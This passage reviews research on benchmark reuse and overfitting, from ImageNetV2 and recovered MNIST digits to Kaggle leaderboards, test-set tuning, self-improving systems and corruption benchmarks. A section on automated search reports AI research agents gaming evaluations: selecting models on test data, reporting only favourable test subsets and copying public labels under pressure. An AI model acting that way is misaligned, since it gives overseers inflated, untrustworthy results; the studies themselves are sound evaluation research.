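Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap caused most of the drop. They tested other explanations, but retuning the networks' settings, for example, recovered only about 0.6 points on CIFAR-10. They also built two more ImageNet test sets by choosing easier pictures from the same Flickr pool. One used only pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the average drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. The other used the ten most-selected pictures in each class, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original images. The choice among correctly labelled pictures could therefore change accuracy by about 14 points, as large as the accuracy range across all the convolutional networks after AlexNet.

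They also acknowledged that reuse of the test set might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which their argument did not rule out. If each published model, old or new, had gained three points by fitting the test images, all would lose three points on new ones, and the slope and rankings would look the same. They wrote that researchers would probably need a new test set from the very same draw as the old one to rule this out.

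### Noise in the selection of ImageNetV2

In the 2019 study, the original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, and the matched new images had 0.73. By this measure the new images were slightly easier to recognise, which made the 11.8-point drop in accuracy puzzling. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to the matching step.

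They argue that ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how often people in general would select a picture, and they compare the problem to sorting coins. About one fair coin in a thousand lands heads ten times in a row, and only further flips can distinguish it from a two-headed coin. Similarly, some mediocre Flickr pictures happened to be selected often by their ten workers, and the team matched them with ImageNet pictures that really were easy to recognise. These lucky pictures were more common in the Flickr pool because it was unfiltered, whereas ImageNet's creators had already filtered theirs for quality. Selecting pictures by these estimates therefore introduced a bias, even though the noise itself favoured neither dataset.

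Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simplified case in which selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a standard family of curves for proportions. With n workers per picture, a fraction n/(n + α + β) of the new test set matches ImageNet as intended, where α and β are parameters that describe the unfiltered pool of Flickr pictures. The rest of the test set looks like that pool. If α and β both equal 2, for example, using ten workers per picture leaves 29% of the test set looking like the unfiltered pool. This share shrinks as workers are added but stays above zero for any finite number of them.

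Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 new workers about each picture. The original images averaged 85.2% and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7%, so the new images, which had appeared to be two points ahead, were now 4.5 points behind. Both averages were higher than before, perhaps because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers and paid them more. That difference in method could raise doubts about the comparison, so they also reanalysed the 2019 team's data. When they matched pictures using five workers' judgements per picture instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if their account is right.

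Finally, they estimated how models would score on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. Reweighting the pictures by the new measurements cut the drop to 5.7 points. That estimate still contains some noise, because 40 workers are a finite sample. The jackknife, a standard correction for this, brought the drop to 4.6 points, and an explicit statistical model of the noise brought it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. By this last estimate, about 8 of the original 11.7 points came from the selection of pictures.

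The correction leaves much less room for a uniform loss from adaptive overfitting, which now has to fit inside the remaining 3.6 points along with other causes the analysis did not model, such as differences between strict and lenient workers. A larger loss is possible only if the new pictures are easier in some other way. The correction also lowers the slope in Engstrom and colleagues' data from 1.13 to 1.01, with an interval of 0.92 to 1.10, so they no longer count a slope above 1 as evidence against overfitting. A slope near 1 is still what one would expect if the images were equally difficult and overfitting were not growing. Even at the bottom of the interval, only about 2 of the 26 points between AlexNet and PNASNet would fail to carry over.

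So the two teams agree that the pictures caused most of the drop, and the second team explains how harder pictures got into the new test set. This explanation applies only to ImageNetV2, because CIFAR-10.1 involved no matching on selection frequencies.

### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1994, comes closer to the test that Recht and colleagues wanted, in which the new test data come from the same draw as the original. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed them from the larger government collection behind MNIST, adjusting their image processing until their training digits matched the official ones almost pixel for pixel. A standard network, LeNet-5, had 0.82% error on the official test digits and 0.81% on the reconstructions of those same digits,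 so the reconstruction process had almost no effect on the error rate.

On the 50,000 recovered digits, which nobody had used for 25 years, errors were slightly higher throughout:

| Model | Official 10,000 digits | Recovered 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
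| Best model tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

A uniform loss would produce this pattern, and Yadav and Bottou conclude that test sets do "rot", but far less than people feared. The effect isn't negligible in relative terms, since VGG-11 makes over 40% more mistakes on the recovered digits, but error rises by at most about 0.4 percentage points for any model listed in their results. Some of that rise may be luck. If the official 10,000 digits happened to be a slightly easy draw, every model would do better on them. The nearest-neighbour classifier offers some evidence for this, because its error also rose even though it has little to tune beyond the number of neighbours.

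The order of the models was almost the same on both sets, and Yadav and Bottou give a statistical reason. Suppose one classifier mislabels 200 of 10,000 digits and another mislabels 170. After only 50 experiments on the same test set, the first classifier's error rate, taken separately, has a cautious 95% interval of 2% ± 0.5%, which includes the second's 1.7%. But the two classifiers share most of their mistakes. If only the first is wrong on 40 digits and only the second is wrong on 10, the comparison depends on just those 50 digits. That split is uneven enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the second is better, even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons.

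This calculation uses the union bound, so it strictly covers only comparisons that researchers fixed in advance. It still explains why models can keep their ranking even when their scores don't hold up. If the sampled test images happen to be easy, all the models score higher, and most of that increase cancels in the difference between two models' scores.

### A hundred and twenty competitions

Kaggle competitions offer the same kind of check on a much larger scale. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, used for the leaderboard during the contest, and a private part, used to pick the winner. The split is usually random, so there is no distribution gap, and a difference between the two scores points to adaptive overfitting or chance. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared the two scores in 120 classification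 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

They looked most closely at the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy. In all but one, public and private accuracy rose together almost one for one. The exception, a contest on detecting surfaces with a robot, did not have a random split. In most competitions, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within two points, and public scores were about as likely to be too low as too high. The five with larger differences were the robot contest, three contests with a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 examples, and one with brain recordings from only seven people.

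Overfitting should be worst among the leading entries, so Roelofs and colleagues repeated the comparison for the top 10% in each contest. In one of the four largest, which had 24,532 submissions, public scores overstated private ones by about a point. In another, the difference was in the opposite direction. Small differences were statistically significant more often than chance alone would explain, especially among the top submissions. This suggests some overfitting, but rarely enough to matter. They tentatively recommend using at least 10,000 test examples.

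These results answer much of the question that Recht and colleagues left open, because a uniform loss would have made private scores consistently lower than public ones. They apply imperfectly to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because anyone can download the labels of those benchmarks, whereas Kaggle contestants never see the test labels and learn about them only through leaderboard scores.

### A test that needs no new images

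Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, looked for overfitting to ImageNet using only the original images. For each test image that a network labels correctly, their method tries shifts of up to five pixels in each direction, searching for one that the network mislabels. If it finds one, the shifted image replaces the original. Images that the network already mislabels stay unchanged.

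The altered set contains more errors, so the method gives each one less weight. If the procedure would move n neighbouring images onto an image the network misclassifies, that error counts as 1/(1 + n). This exactly offsets the extra errors if a slightly shifted image is as likely to occur as the original. The weighted and ordinary errors then estimate the same quantity for a network independent of the test set, and should differ only by chance. If a network has been fitted to the exact test images, its ordinary error should be too low, and comparing it with the weighted error should reveal this.

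The method detected no overfitting to ImageNet's test images. For the network VGG-16, the p-value was 0.96, so chance could easily have produced the observed difference. For ResNet-50, which Werpachowski and colleagues trained 120 times, it was 1.

These results are weak evidence, because the method may be too weak to find overfitting in a set of this size. Networks certainly fit their training images, and the method detected this with great confidence when applied to all of the nearly 1.3 million training images, but it detected nothing in samples of them about as large as the test set. Werpachowski and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also think real overfitting to ImageNet was unlikely, partly because training a network on it was long too expensive for people to try many designs.

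### Rankings travel better than scores

In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt draws the general lesson from this work that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but model rankings do. He regards these rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. His strongest example is *ImageNot* (2024), which introduces a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible, full of noisy material from the web. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era network designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on earlier ones by a similar amount.

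This claim is about methods, since each design is trained on the new data before it is tested. It does not mean that a network trained on ImageNet would work on ImageNot's pictures.

Results from language research are mostly similar. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained and tested 20 methods on each of 32 collections of reading-comprehension questions. All 20 methods had been developed with one popular collection, SQuAD, in mind. Among six collections with human-written questions, any two ranked roughly 85% to 97% of the pairs of methods in the same order. Agreement was poor for bAbI, a set of artificial puzzles, and weaker for a collection built from CNN news stories, mainly because two versions of one method did badly there. Liu and colleagues suspect that parts of that method's text processing suited SQuAD in particular,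 which suggests that a method can owe some of its rank to the benchmark its developers had in mind, even when rankings generally agree.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet replications as evidence that distribution shift explains most of the drops in accuracy, then examines whether rankings survive deliberate tuning on the test data. The evidence is still incomplete outside the most popular tasks. According to *HARENA* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, researchers have worried about overfitting to that field's long-used datasets, but nobody has measured it.

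Hardt does not expect the stable rankings of the ImageNet era to extend to today's language models. Each model has learned from a different and mostly unknown part of the internet, so a weaker model may rank higher because its training data included more material like the test. Many language benchmarks also combine a large number of tasks into one ranking, and adding some weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top. Allouah and Duchi are also cautious, because the reassuring evidence comes from leaderboards with a single score.

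### What matched photographs leave untested

All of these replications use new images of the same kind as the originals. The equivalent for ImageNet-C would be to apply its 15 corruptions to the photographs in ImageNetV2, but this would not test whether results depend on the choice of corruptions. Patch Gaussian, a noise augmentation, would probably keep most of its gain in such a test, even though little of that gain carried over to dissimilar corruptions.

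The preserved rankings also leave open whether repeated use erodes robustness benchmarks, since they mostly compare the ordinary accuracy of models built for ordinary accuracy. Recht and colleagues did include one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy on the new images was almost exactly what the fitted line predicts from its accuracy on the original test set, so training against small, deliberate pixel changes had given it no extra protection against a slightly different set of photographs.

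## Experiments that tune models on the test set on purpose

Studies of new test sets can only look for traces of adaptive overfitting, because nobody recorded how often developers used the old ones. In 2026, several teams caused the overfitting on purpose. They controlled which scores guided each choice and held out other data, so they could measure how much of a gain came from reusing the same examples.

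### Choosing hyperparameters on test data

A hyperparameter is a setting that the developer chooses and the network does not learn, such as the size of each training step. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models for *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* to measure how much a developer gains by choosing these settings on test data. They used eight network designs on each of five benchmarks. These were CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (a small set of artificial signals) and three language tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

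They repeated the following procedure 30 times for every design:

1. Pool the labelled examples and draw a training set from them at random, with replacement. Split the examples left over, about 37% of the pool, into equal validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 random configurations of the hyperparameters, including the random seed, and train a model with each.
3. Select the model with the highest validation accuracy. From the same 30 models, also select the one with the highest test accuracy.
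4. Compare the two selected models on the test set.

The adaptive overfitting gap is the difference between their scores:

gap = test accuracy of the test-selected model − test accuracy of the validation-selected model

The gap cannot be negative, because the test-selected model is the best of the 30 on that test set. The validation and test sets are random halves of the same data, so selecting on either one gives equally good models on average. The mean gap therefore also estimates how much tuning on the test set overstates a model's accuracy.

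| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Mean gap, in points | Runs with no gap | Changes in the ranking of designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 48.3% | None |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 | 20.0% | One neighbouring pair |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 12.9% | One neighbouring pair |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 41.2% | None |
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 | 25.8% | None |

The effect was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark, but the criterion was easy to meet. Fregonara and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for test tuning and required a win rate reliably above 50%. Test tuning can never lose, so its win rate exceeds 50% as soon as the two rules sometimes disagree. The size of the gap is more informative, and on CIFAR-10 it is tiny.

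One reason is that the two rules often select the same configuration. They did so in 98% of the tied CIFAR-10 runs, where looking at the test set therefore gained nothing. Ties were still common in a larger search, with one MNIST-1D network producing them in 16 of 30 runs with 100 configurations and 10,000 test examples.

Fregonara and colleagues also compared the gap with run-to-run noise, the standard deviation of the validation-selected model's test accuracy over the 30 runs. The mean gap was smaller than this noise in 20 of the 24 cases from CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and MRPC, and in 15 of the 16 from the other two tasks. Unlike this noise, however, test tuning only raises scores. On CIFAR-10, for example, ResNet-44 averaged 93.61% and a VGG network 93.58% when both were tuned on validation data. Tuning the VGG network on the test set lifted it to 93.71%, above the ResNet-44 tuned on validation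 data. The study's rankings held up because it tuned every design the same way.

The team also tested the selected CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, the replication set. The validation-selected models averaged 86.16% and the test-selected ones 86.12%. The test-selected models' advantage therefore disappeared on other images, as expected if it came from luck with one test set.

### Published code that tunes on the reported split

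Many developers already work this way. The test labels for GLUE, the collection that contains the three language tasks, are not public, so as with ImageNet, researchers report results on the validation data and often tune on it too. Fregonara and colleagues found that PyTorch's official ImageNet example measures validation accuracy after every pass through the training data and keeps the version of the network that scores best. The code for three well-known image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, labels the validation split "test". BERT's developers searched over hyperparameters and, for small tasks, random restarts for their influential language model, then chose the version that did best on the validation data, which others treat as the test set.

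These habits involve different amounts of tuning. Picking the best moment to stop training gives a developer fewer chances of a lucky score than searching over hyperparameters and restarts. If groups differ in how much they tune, their scores on a public leaderboard may not rise evenly, as scores did in the experiment. Fregonara and colleagues want researchers to report test tuning openly, which would at least let readers see such differences.

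The experiment tests only a mild form of reuse, because earlier scores don't affect what random search tries next. This makes it similar to testing models that were fixed in advance. The experiment also covers a single search, not the accumulated choices of thousands of groups.

Tuning is riskier on small datasets, even when developers don't tune on the test set. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) found that in about 10% of cases, excessive tuning led to a configuration that generalised worse than the default or the first one tried.

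### Research agents under an information limit

AI research agents make the search adaptive because these language models write code, run experiments and use the results to decide what to try next. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave such agents eight tasks, including CIFAR-10, ImageNet, income prediction and language modelling. Each agent, a Claude Opus model, could submit trained models and see their validation scores, but not the validation examples. They also kept a holdout set of the same size that no agent could query. After up to several hundred attempts per task, validation and holdout scores still moved closely together.

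Bertran and colleagues suspected that Arora and Zhang's description-length argument explains this. To test it, they had another agent compress the strategy behind each new best model into at most 32 tokens (words or word fragments). A fresh agent then received only this prompt, the training data and some starter code. In 38 of 41 cases, its model came within 5% of the original's validation score. One language-modelling strategy contained about 30 non-default choices, yet its performance held up when it was compressed to 16 tokens and dropped only at eight.

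The 5% allowance is generous because it is relative: if the original model has 94% accuracy, a successor with 89.5% still passes. On a sentiment task, agents with a blank prompt averaged 91.1%, while the best models reached about 94%. A blank prompt would therefore have passed on that task, although it would have failed by a wide margin on a gene-expression task. The test can show that a strategy's large gains are reproducible, but it can't show this for an improvement of half a point.

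The formal guarantee for short prompts is weak too. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the union bound over all possible 32-token prompts allows an error of about 20 percentage points on 5,000 validation examples. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, since it counts every string of tokens, most of which would make no sense as a strategy. The bound also applies only to the fresh agent's model, not to the original.

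They obtained a firmer guarantee by limiting what the agent learns during the search. In this version of the Ladder, the agent gets one bit after each submission, indicating whether the model beat the previous best. On all eight tasks, these agents matched or slightly exceeded the holdout performance of agents that saw full scores, so the agents evidently made little use of the exact numbers.

Limiting feedback to one bit per submission would not be enough protection alone, because the majority-vote attack works with that much feedback. The experiment also stopped each search after 50 submissions or seven improvements. The timing of the improvements then fully describes the feedback up to the seventh. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so there are about 14 million possible histories, or 24 bits. On 5,000 examples, this guarantees with 95% confidence that the seventh improvement's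 score is within 4.7 points of the model's true accuracy. For CIFAR-10, where accuracy was about 94%, a sharper calculation puts the true accuracy at most 2.5 points below the score and 2.0 above it. Across the five classification tasks, validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points.

For CIFAR-10, the experiment cannot detect any overfitting that researchers caused before it began. Bertran and colleagues made their validation and holdout sets by splitting the standard test set in half. If years of published work had favoured methods that happen to suit those 10,000 images, accuracy would be inflated on both halves. The language model has presumably learned from that work, so a short prompt can refer to a technique that became popular through its CIFAR-10 results. Arora and Zhang's imagined referee, who knows nothing published after the test set appeared, does not have this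 advantage. Bertran and colleagues note that fresh datasets would address the related worry that the model has memorised validation examples.

### When agents can read the validation data

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit by giving them the labelled validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score whatever the consequences. They also made overfitting easier on several tasks. For CIFAR-10, for example, they cut the validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and mislabelled 10% of the training and validation images.

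The team examined 102 points at which an agent had set a new record. At 38 of them, the validation score was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the holdout score. The agents generally found that training on the validation examples was the surest method. Some fine-tuned a finished network on them, and others added them to the training set.

Fresh agents without access to the validation data then tried to reproduce each record from a prompt of up to 128 tokens. They fell more than 5% short of the record in all 38 cases of overfitting and in 6 of the other 64 cases. The check therefore catches gross exploitation reliably, with a false-alarm rate of 9%.

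Training on the test labels differs from the gradual overfitting that might occur on a public benchmark as thousands of people compare scores. It gives little evidence about whether compression would expose a one-point gain built up from many small choices. Still, agents working on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-C can find the labels online, so the experiment is realistic in that respect.

### Self-improving systems

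A self-improving system proposes changes to itself or to another program, keeps those that score well, and builds on them. If it uses the same benchmark throughout, some accepted changes may help only on that benchmark. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how often this happens in a fairly simple setting. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, repeatedly edited a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. Each run had 200 rounds of up to eight proposals, allowing up to 1,600 comparisons on one evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Another 50,000 examples, which the system never used, showed whether each accepted change was a real improvement.

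The table gives total acceptances and average accuracy over 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples. An acceptance is false if the change did not raise accuracy on the 50,000 separate examples.

| Rule for accepting a change | False acceptances | True gain, in points | Overstatement of the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the largest gain | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Same, but edit one of the four best programs so far ("Elite") | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
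| Require significance at the 5% level | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Divide the 5% among 1,600 comparisons | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE, the method of Sun and colleagues | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

The final programs improved by about seven points, and their scores overstated this improvement by less than half a point, even though up to a fifth of the accepted changes were false. Most false changes must have done little harm, and the worst one under the simplest rule lost 0.89 points. For comparison, the majority-vote attack on coin-flip labels would gain about 26 points with 1,600 submissions and 2,000 examples. With 10,000 evaluation examples, the overstatement under the simplest rule fell to 0.15 points, although 71 accepted changes were still false.

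REUSE tells the system only whether it has accepted a change, and demands stronger evidence as the search goes on. It looks at the examples on which the proposed and current programs disagree, and calculates how likely the proposal's lead would be if each disagreement were a coin flip. For round t, after p acceptances and with K proposals per round, the permitted error probability for each comparison is

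δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

Here α is the risk of any false acceptance in the whole run, set at 5%. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances among the earlier rounds, and the powers of K count the possible choices of the winning proposal at each acceptance and of the proposal now being tested. The formula applies the union bound over every history of decisions that could have led to the current comparison.

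Sun and colleagues allocate half of δ to the acceptance test and half to a guaranteed minimum for the improvement. Suppose there is one proposal per round and it disagrees with the current program on 100 examples. To be accepted, the proposal must be right on at least 63 of them in the first round, and on at least 72 in the fifth round if three earlier proposals were accepted.

REUSE achieved the high true gain in the table partly by screening proposals on a separate development set of 20,000 examples before applying this test. In a follow-up of ten runs, it used the 2,000 evaluation examples only about four times per run. A variant that used them in every round also made no false acceptances, but it accepted just one change per run on average. The guarantees are also conservative. In the follow-up, REUSE could certify an improvement of only 0.74 points, while the actual gain averaged 6.38.

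### Longer searches and stronger agents

Researchers had reported that agents began to overfit within a day of searching on Kaggle competitions. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) reproduced this when agents calculated their own validation scores. The average share of human entries the agents beat fell from 56.8% at 24 hours to 56.3% at 72 hours. When the team fixed the data split, hid the labels and did the scoring itself, that share rose from 71.8% to 76.0% over the same period. Choosing the final program on data the search had already used worked almost as well as choosing it on untouched data. They conclude that lucky splits and faulty scoring code had caused the earlier decline, but warn that true overfitting may appear with more computing power.

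Gains can also carry over to benchmarks that weren't used for selection. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a system rewrite a research agent for eight days. The system graded about 100 versions on the same hidden data and accepted seven improvements. The final version beat the original on four outside benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. But an earlier version did better than the final one on two of the four, so the later progress on the selection tasks did not carry over to every outside benchmark.

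A fixed benchmark can limit a search for better agents even when it doesn't inflate their scores. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents that evolved on the same 76 mathematical problems kept changing their code long after they had solved a stable subset, mostly around the same narrow set of solutions. The two highest-scoring of these agents solved 32.0% and 26.6% of separate test problems. When the benchmark grew harder as the agents evolved, the best agent solved 45.1%. The comparison somewhat favors the changing benchmark, because nine of its agents were evaluated on the test problems and only two from the fixed benchmark were.

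Automated search so far supports the reassuring results from human research, provided that the agents cannot see the labels and the evaluation set has thousands of examples. But these searches are still small. One run made at most 1,600 comparisons, and none of the experiments tested thousands of agents working on the same public benchmark and learning from each other's scores, which a company could do.

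Access to the labels is the more immediate problem. In a pilot study for *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents received published research code and data and tried to improve the reported score. On 5 of 12 tasks they gamed the evaluation, for instance by using test data to select models or by reporting only a favourable part of the test set. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a user kept pressing agents to raise a score on public data. Agents took shortcuts such as copying the public labels in 403 runs, and stronger models did so more often. Instructing agents not to use the labels mostly stopped this. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents stopped memorising answers once their instructions mentioned a held-out test.

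### Accuracy on the same kind of data

Apart from a few outside tasks such as weather forecasting, these experiments measure performance on new examples of the same kind as the old ones. None tests whether image classifiers tuned on one set of corruptions perform well on others. The safeguards would not reveal such a failure. If an agent raised its ImageNet-C score by training on motion-blurred photographs, a fresh agent could reproduce the gain from a short prompt, and the gain would rightly pass REUSE because it is real for the benchmark's own corruptions.

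## Testing corruption defences on corruptions they were not built for

Shortly before ImageNet-C appeared, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested whether a network that has learned to cope with one distortion can also cope with another. They trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch on photographs from 16 broad ImageNet categories, such as dogs and trucks, applying a different distortion to the photographs for each copy. They then tested every copy on all the distortions.

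Each copy easily beat human observers on the distortion it had trained on. The training helped slightly on a few other distortions and hurt performance on others. The clearest failure involved salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either did little better than guessing on the other.

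Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on every distortion except one of these kinds of noise. The networks reached high accuracy on all eight distortions they were trained on but only 11% to 14% on the missing noise. Random guessing would score about 6%, and a network trained on the missing noise scored over 70%.

People generalise much better than networks do. In 82,880 laboratory trials, human observers handled most of 12 distortions better than three standard networks did, including many distortions they could not have seen before. Broad robustness is therefore possible in principle, but training networks on a list of distortions did not produce it.

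### Raising ImageNet-C scores within the rules

Later methods made training images more varied to try to stop networks from memorising particular distortions. *AugMix* (2019) introduced a method of the same name, which runs a training image through several random chains of simple operations, such as shifting it sideways or inverting its brightest pixels, and blends the results. Blending keeps the image recognisable, whereas a long chain of operations soon ruins it. AugMix also penalises the network for responding differently to altered copies of the same image.

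*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced DeepAugment, which passes training images through two other networks, one built to compress images and one to enlarge them. It disturbs the networks' internal values so that they return distorted images, and the classifier trains on both the clean and distorted images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich had asked researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, and neither method does. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, comes much closer to breaking this rule than the other method. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) trains ResNet-50 with patches up to 250 pixels wide, although the network's input images are only 224 pixels wide. A large patch can therefore cover a whole image, which makes the result almost the same as ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise.

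*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) showed how much a permitted shortcut could raise ImageNet-C scores. One of its baseline networks trained on speckle noise, which is stronger on brighter pixels and is one of the four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning. This network labelled 46.4% of ImageNet-C's images correctly, more than almost all earlier methods. The paper's own method, adversarial noise training (ANT), learns which noise causes the classifier the most errors and trains the classifier on it. The paper acknowledges that training on noise overfits to the benchmark's noise category, so it also reports results that exclude that category.

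### Measuring how close training comes to the test

Mintun and colleagues suspected that much of these methods' success comes from training on images that resemble the benchmark's corruptions, even if none are exact copies. To test this, they needed to measure how similar two alterations look.

They start with a network that has trained with only ordinary augmentation. For an image x, let h(x) be the list of values in the network's last hidden layer, just before it chooses a label. An alteration t, such as a particular blur, changes these values. Its average effect over a fixed sample of images gives its position in what Mintun and colleagues call a feature space:

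f(t) = average over x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

Two alterations lie close together in this space if they change the network's internal values in similar ways, whatever algorithms produce them.

A training method produces many different alterations, so researchers must choose which to compare with a given corruption, and averages work badly. In a small experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in training, the distance between the average training alteration and the average impulse noise grew steadily, but the test error stayed low until that share was almost zero. They attribute this to networks' ability to memorise rare examples, which means a few similar images are enough to keep the error low.

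They therefore measure the distance to the closest alteration. The minimal sample distance between a training method and a corruption is

d = minimum over a in A of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

Here A is a sample of 100,000 alterations that the method can produce, the average is over 100 random examples c of the corruption, and the double bars mean straight-line distance. The method's distance to fog is small even if only one of the 100,000 alterations looks like fog.

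To find out whether this distance predicts errors, Mintun and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible subsets of AugMix's nine simple operations, five geometric and four that change colours. They then calculated the rank correlation between distance and error on CIFAR-10-C across the 512 training schemes, which equals 1 if the two orderings match exactly. The correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and reached 0.90 for impulse noise. It was weak for the other three, brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35).

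Such a correlation could have another cause, because a scheme with more operations produces more kinds of alteration, which tends to shorten the distance and may also improve the network in other ways. Mintun and colleagues also ran a more convincing experiment, which used the same nine operations throughout. They generated 100,000 AugMix alterations, ranked them by their distance from CIFAR-10-C's corruptions and trained networks on selected subsets. Networks trained on about 100 of the closest alterations outperformed those trained on the full range, and networks trained on larger sets of close alterations did so by about one percentage point. Networks trained on the least similar alterations did about five points worse than those trained on the full range.

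In *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) proved that an idealised version of DeepAugment becomes reliable on future corruptions as the training data grow, provided that its training alterations cover every corruption that can occur. To check this condition, they searched for changes to their image-processing networks that would reproduce the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. They found close matches for most of them, with brightness and snow the main exceptions.

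Calian and colleagues' method optimises these disturbances to make the classifier fail. Combined with AugMix and DeepAugment, it cut the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.37% to 7.83%, a record at the time. The coverage check helps explain this result, but it also gives reason to doubt that the error would stay so low on corruptions the networks cannot imitate.

### Choosing ten dissimilar corruptions

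If similarity explains much of the progress on ImageNet-C, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark to test this and named it ImageNet-C-bar, written with a bar over the C. They chose its corruptions as follows:

1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from public image filters and noise generators, each at ten severities that still let people recognise the picture.
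2. They assembled 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions, with five severities of each. They kept the average error of an ordinary network on each set within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
3. For each corruption in a set, they measured the distance to the nearest ImageNet-C corruption.
4. They repeated the sampling five times and kept the ten corruptions that added most to the average distance.

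The second step keeps the search from choosing the most destructive corruptions, which would probably lie far from everything else. The final set includes checkerboard patterns, concentric sine waves, sparkles, light refraction and several unusual kinds of noise. An ordinary ResNet-50 has almost the same error on both benchmarks, about 58%. Mintun and colleagues fixed the selection procedure before looking at results for any robustness method, so they could not have picked corruptions to make a particular method perform badly.

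### How much of each gain survives

All the augmentation methods tested had higher error on the new benchmark than on the old one. The table gives each method's improvement over ordinary training, in percentage points of error, calculated from the published results. AutoAugment alters images in ways chosen to improve accuracy on clean images, and Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in the style of other pictures.

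| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| ANT | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix were nearly tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept almost five times as much of its gain on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian fell from fifth place among the seven methods to last, while the two strongest methods kept their places. By contrast, Recht and colleagues found that the ranking of models barely changed on new photographs. The figures for ANT and the two DeepAugment rows are less exact because those networks came from the original papers and were trained with different settings.

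Mintun and colleagues tested five stronger networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation, to check whether the new corruptions are harder for any network that is better than the baseline. Three had lower error on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, by 2.3 to 3.4 points. One had almost the same error on both, and one had 1.1 points more error on ImageNet-C-bar. Since these networks show no consistent decline, the losses in the table probably come from the augmentation methods.

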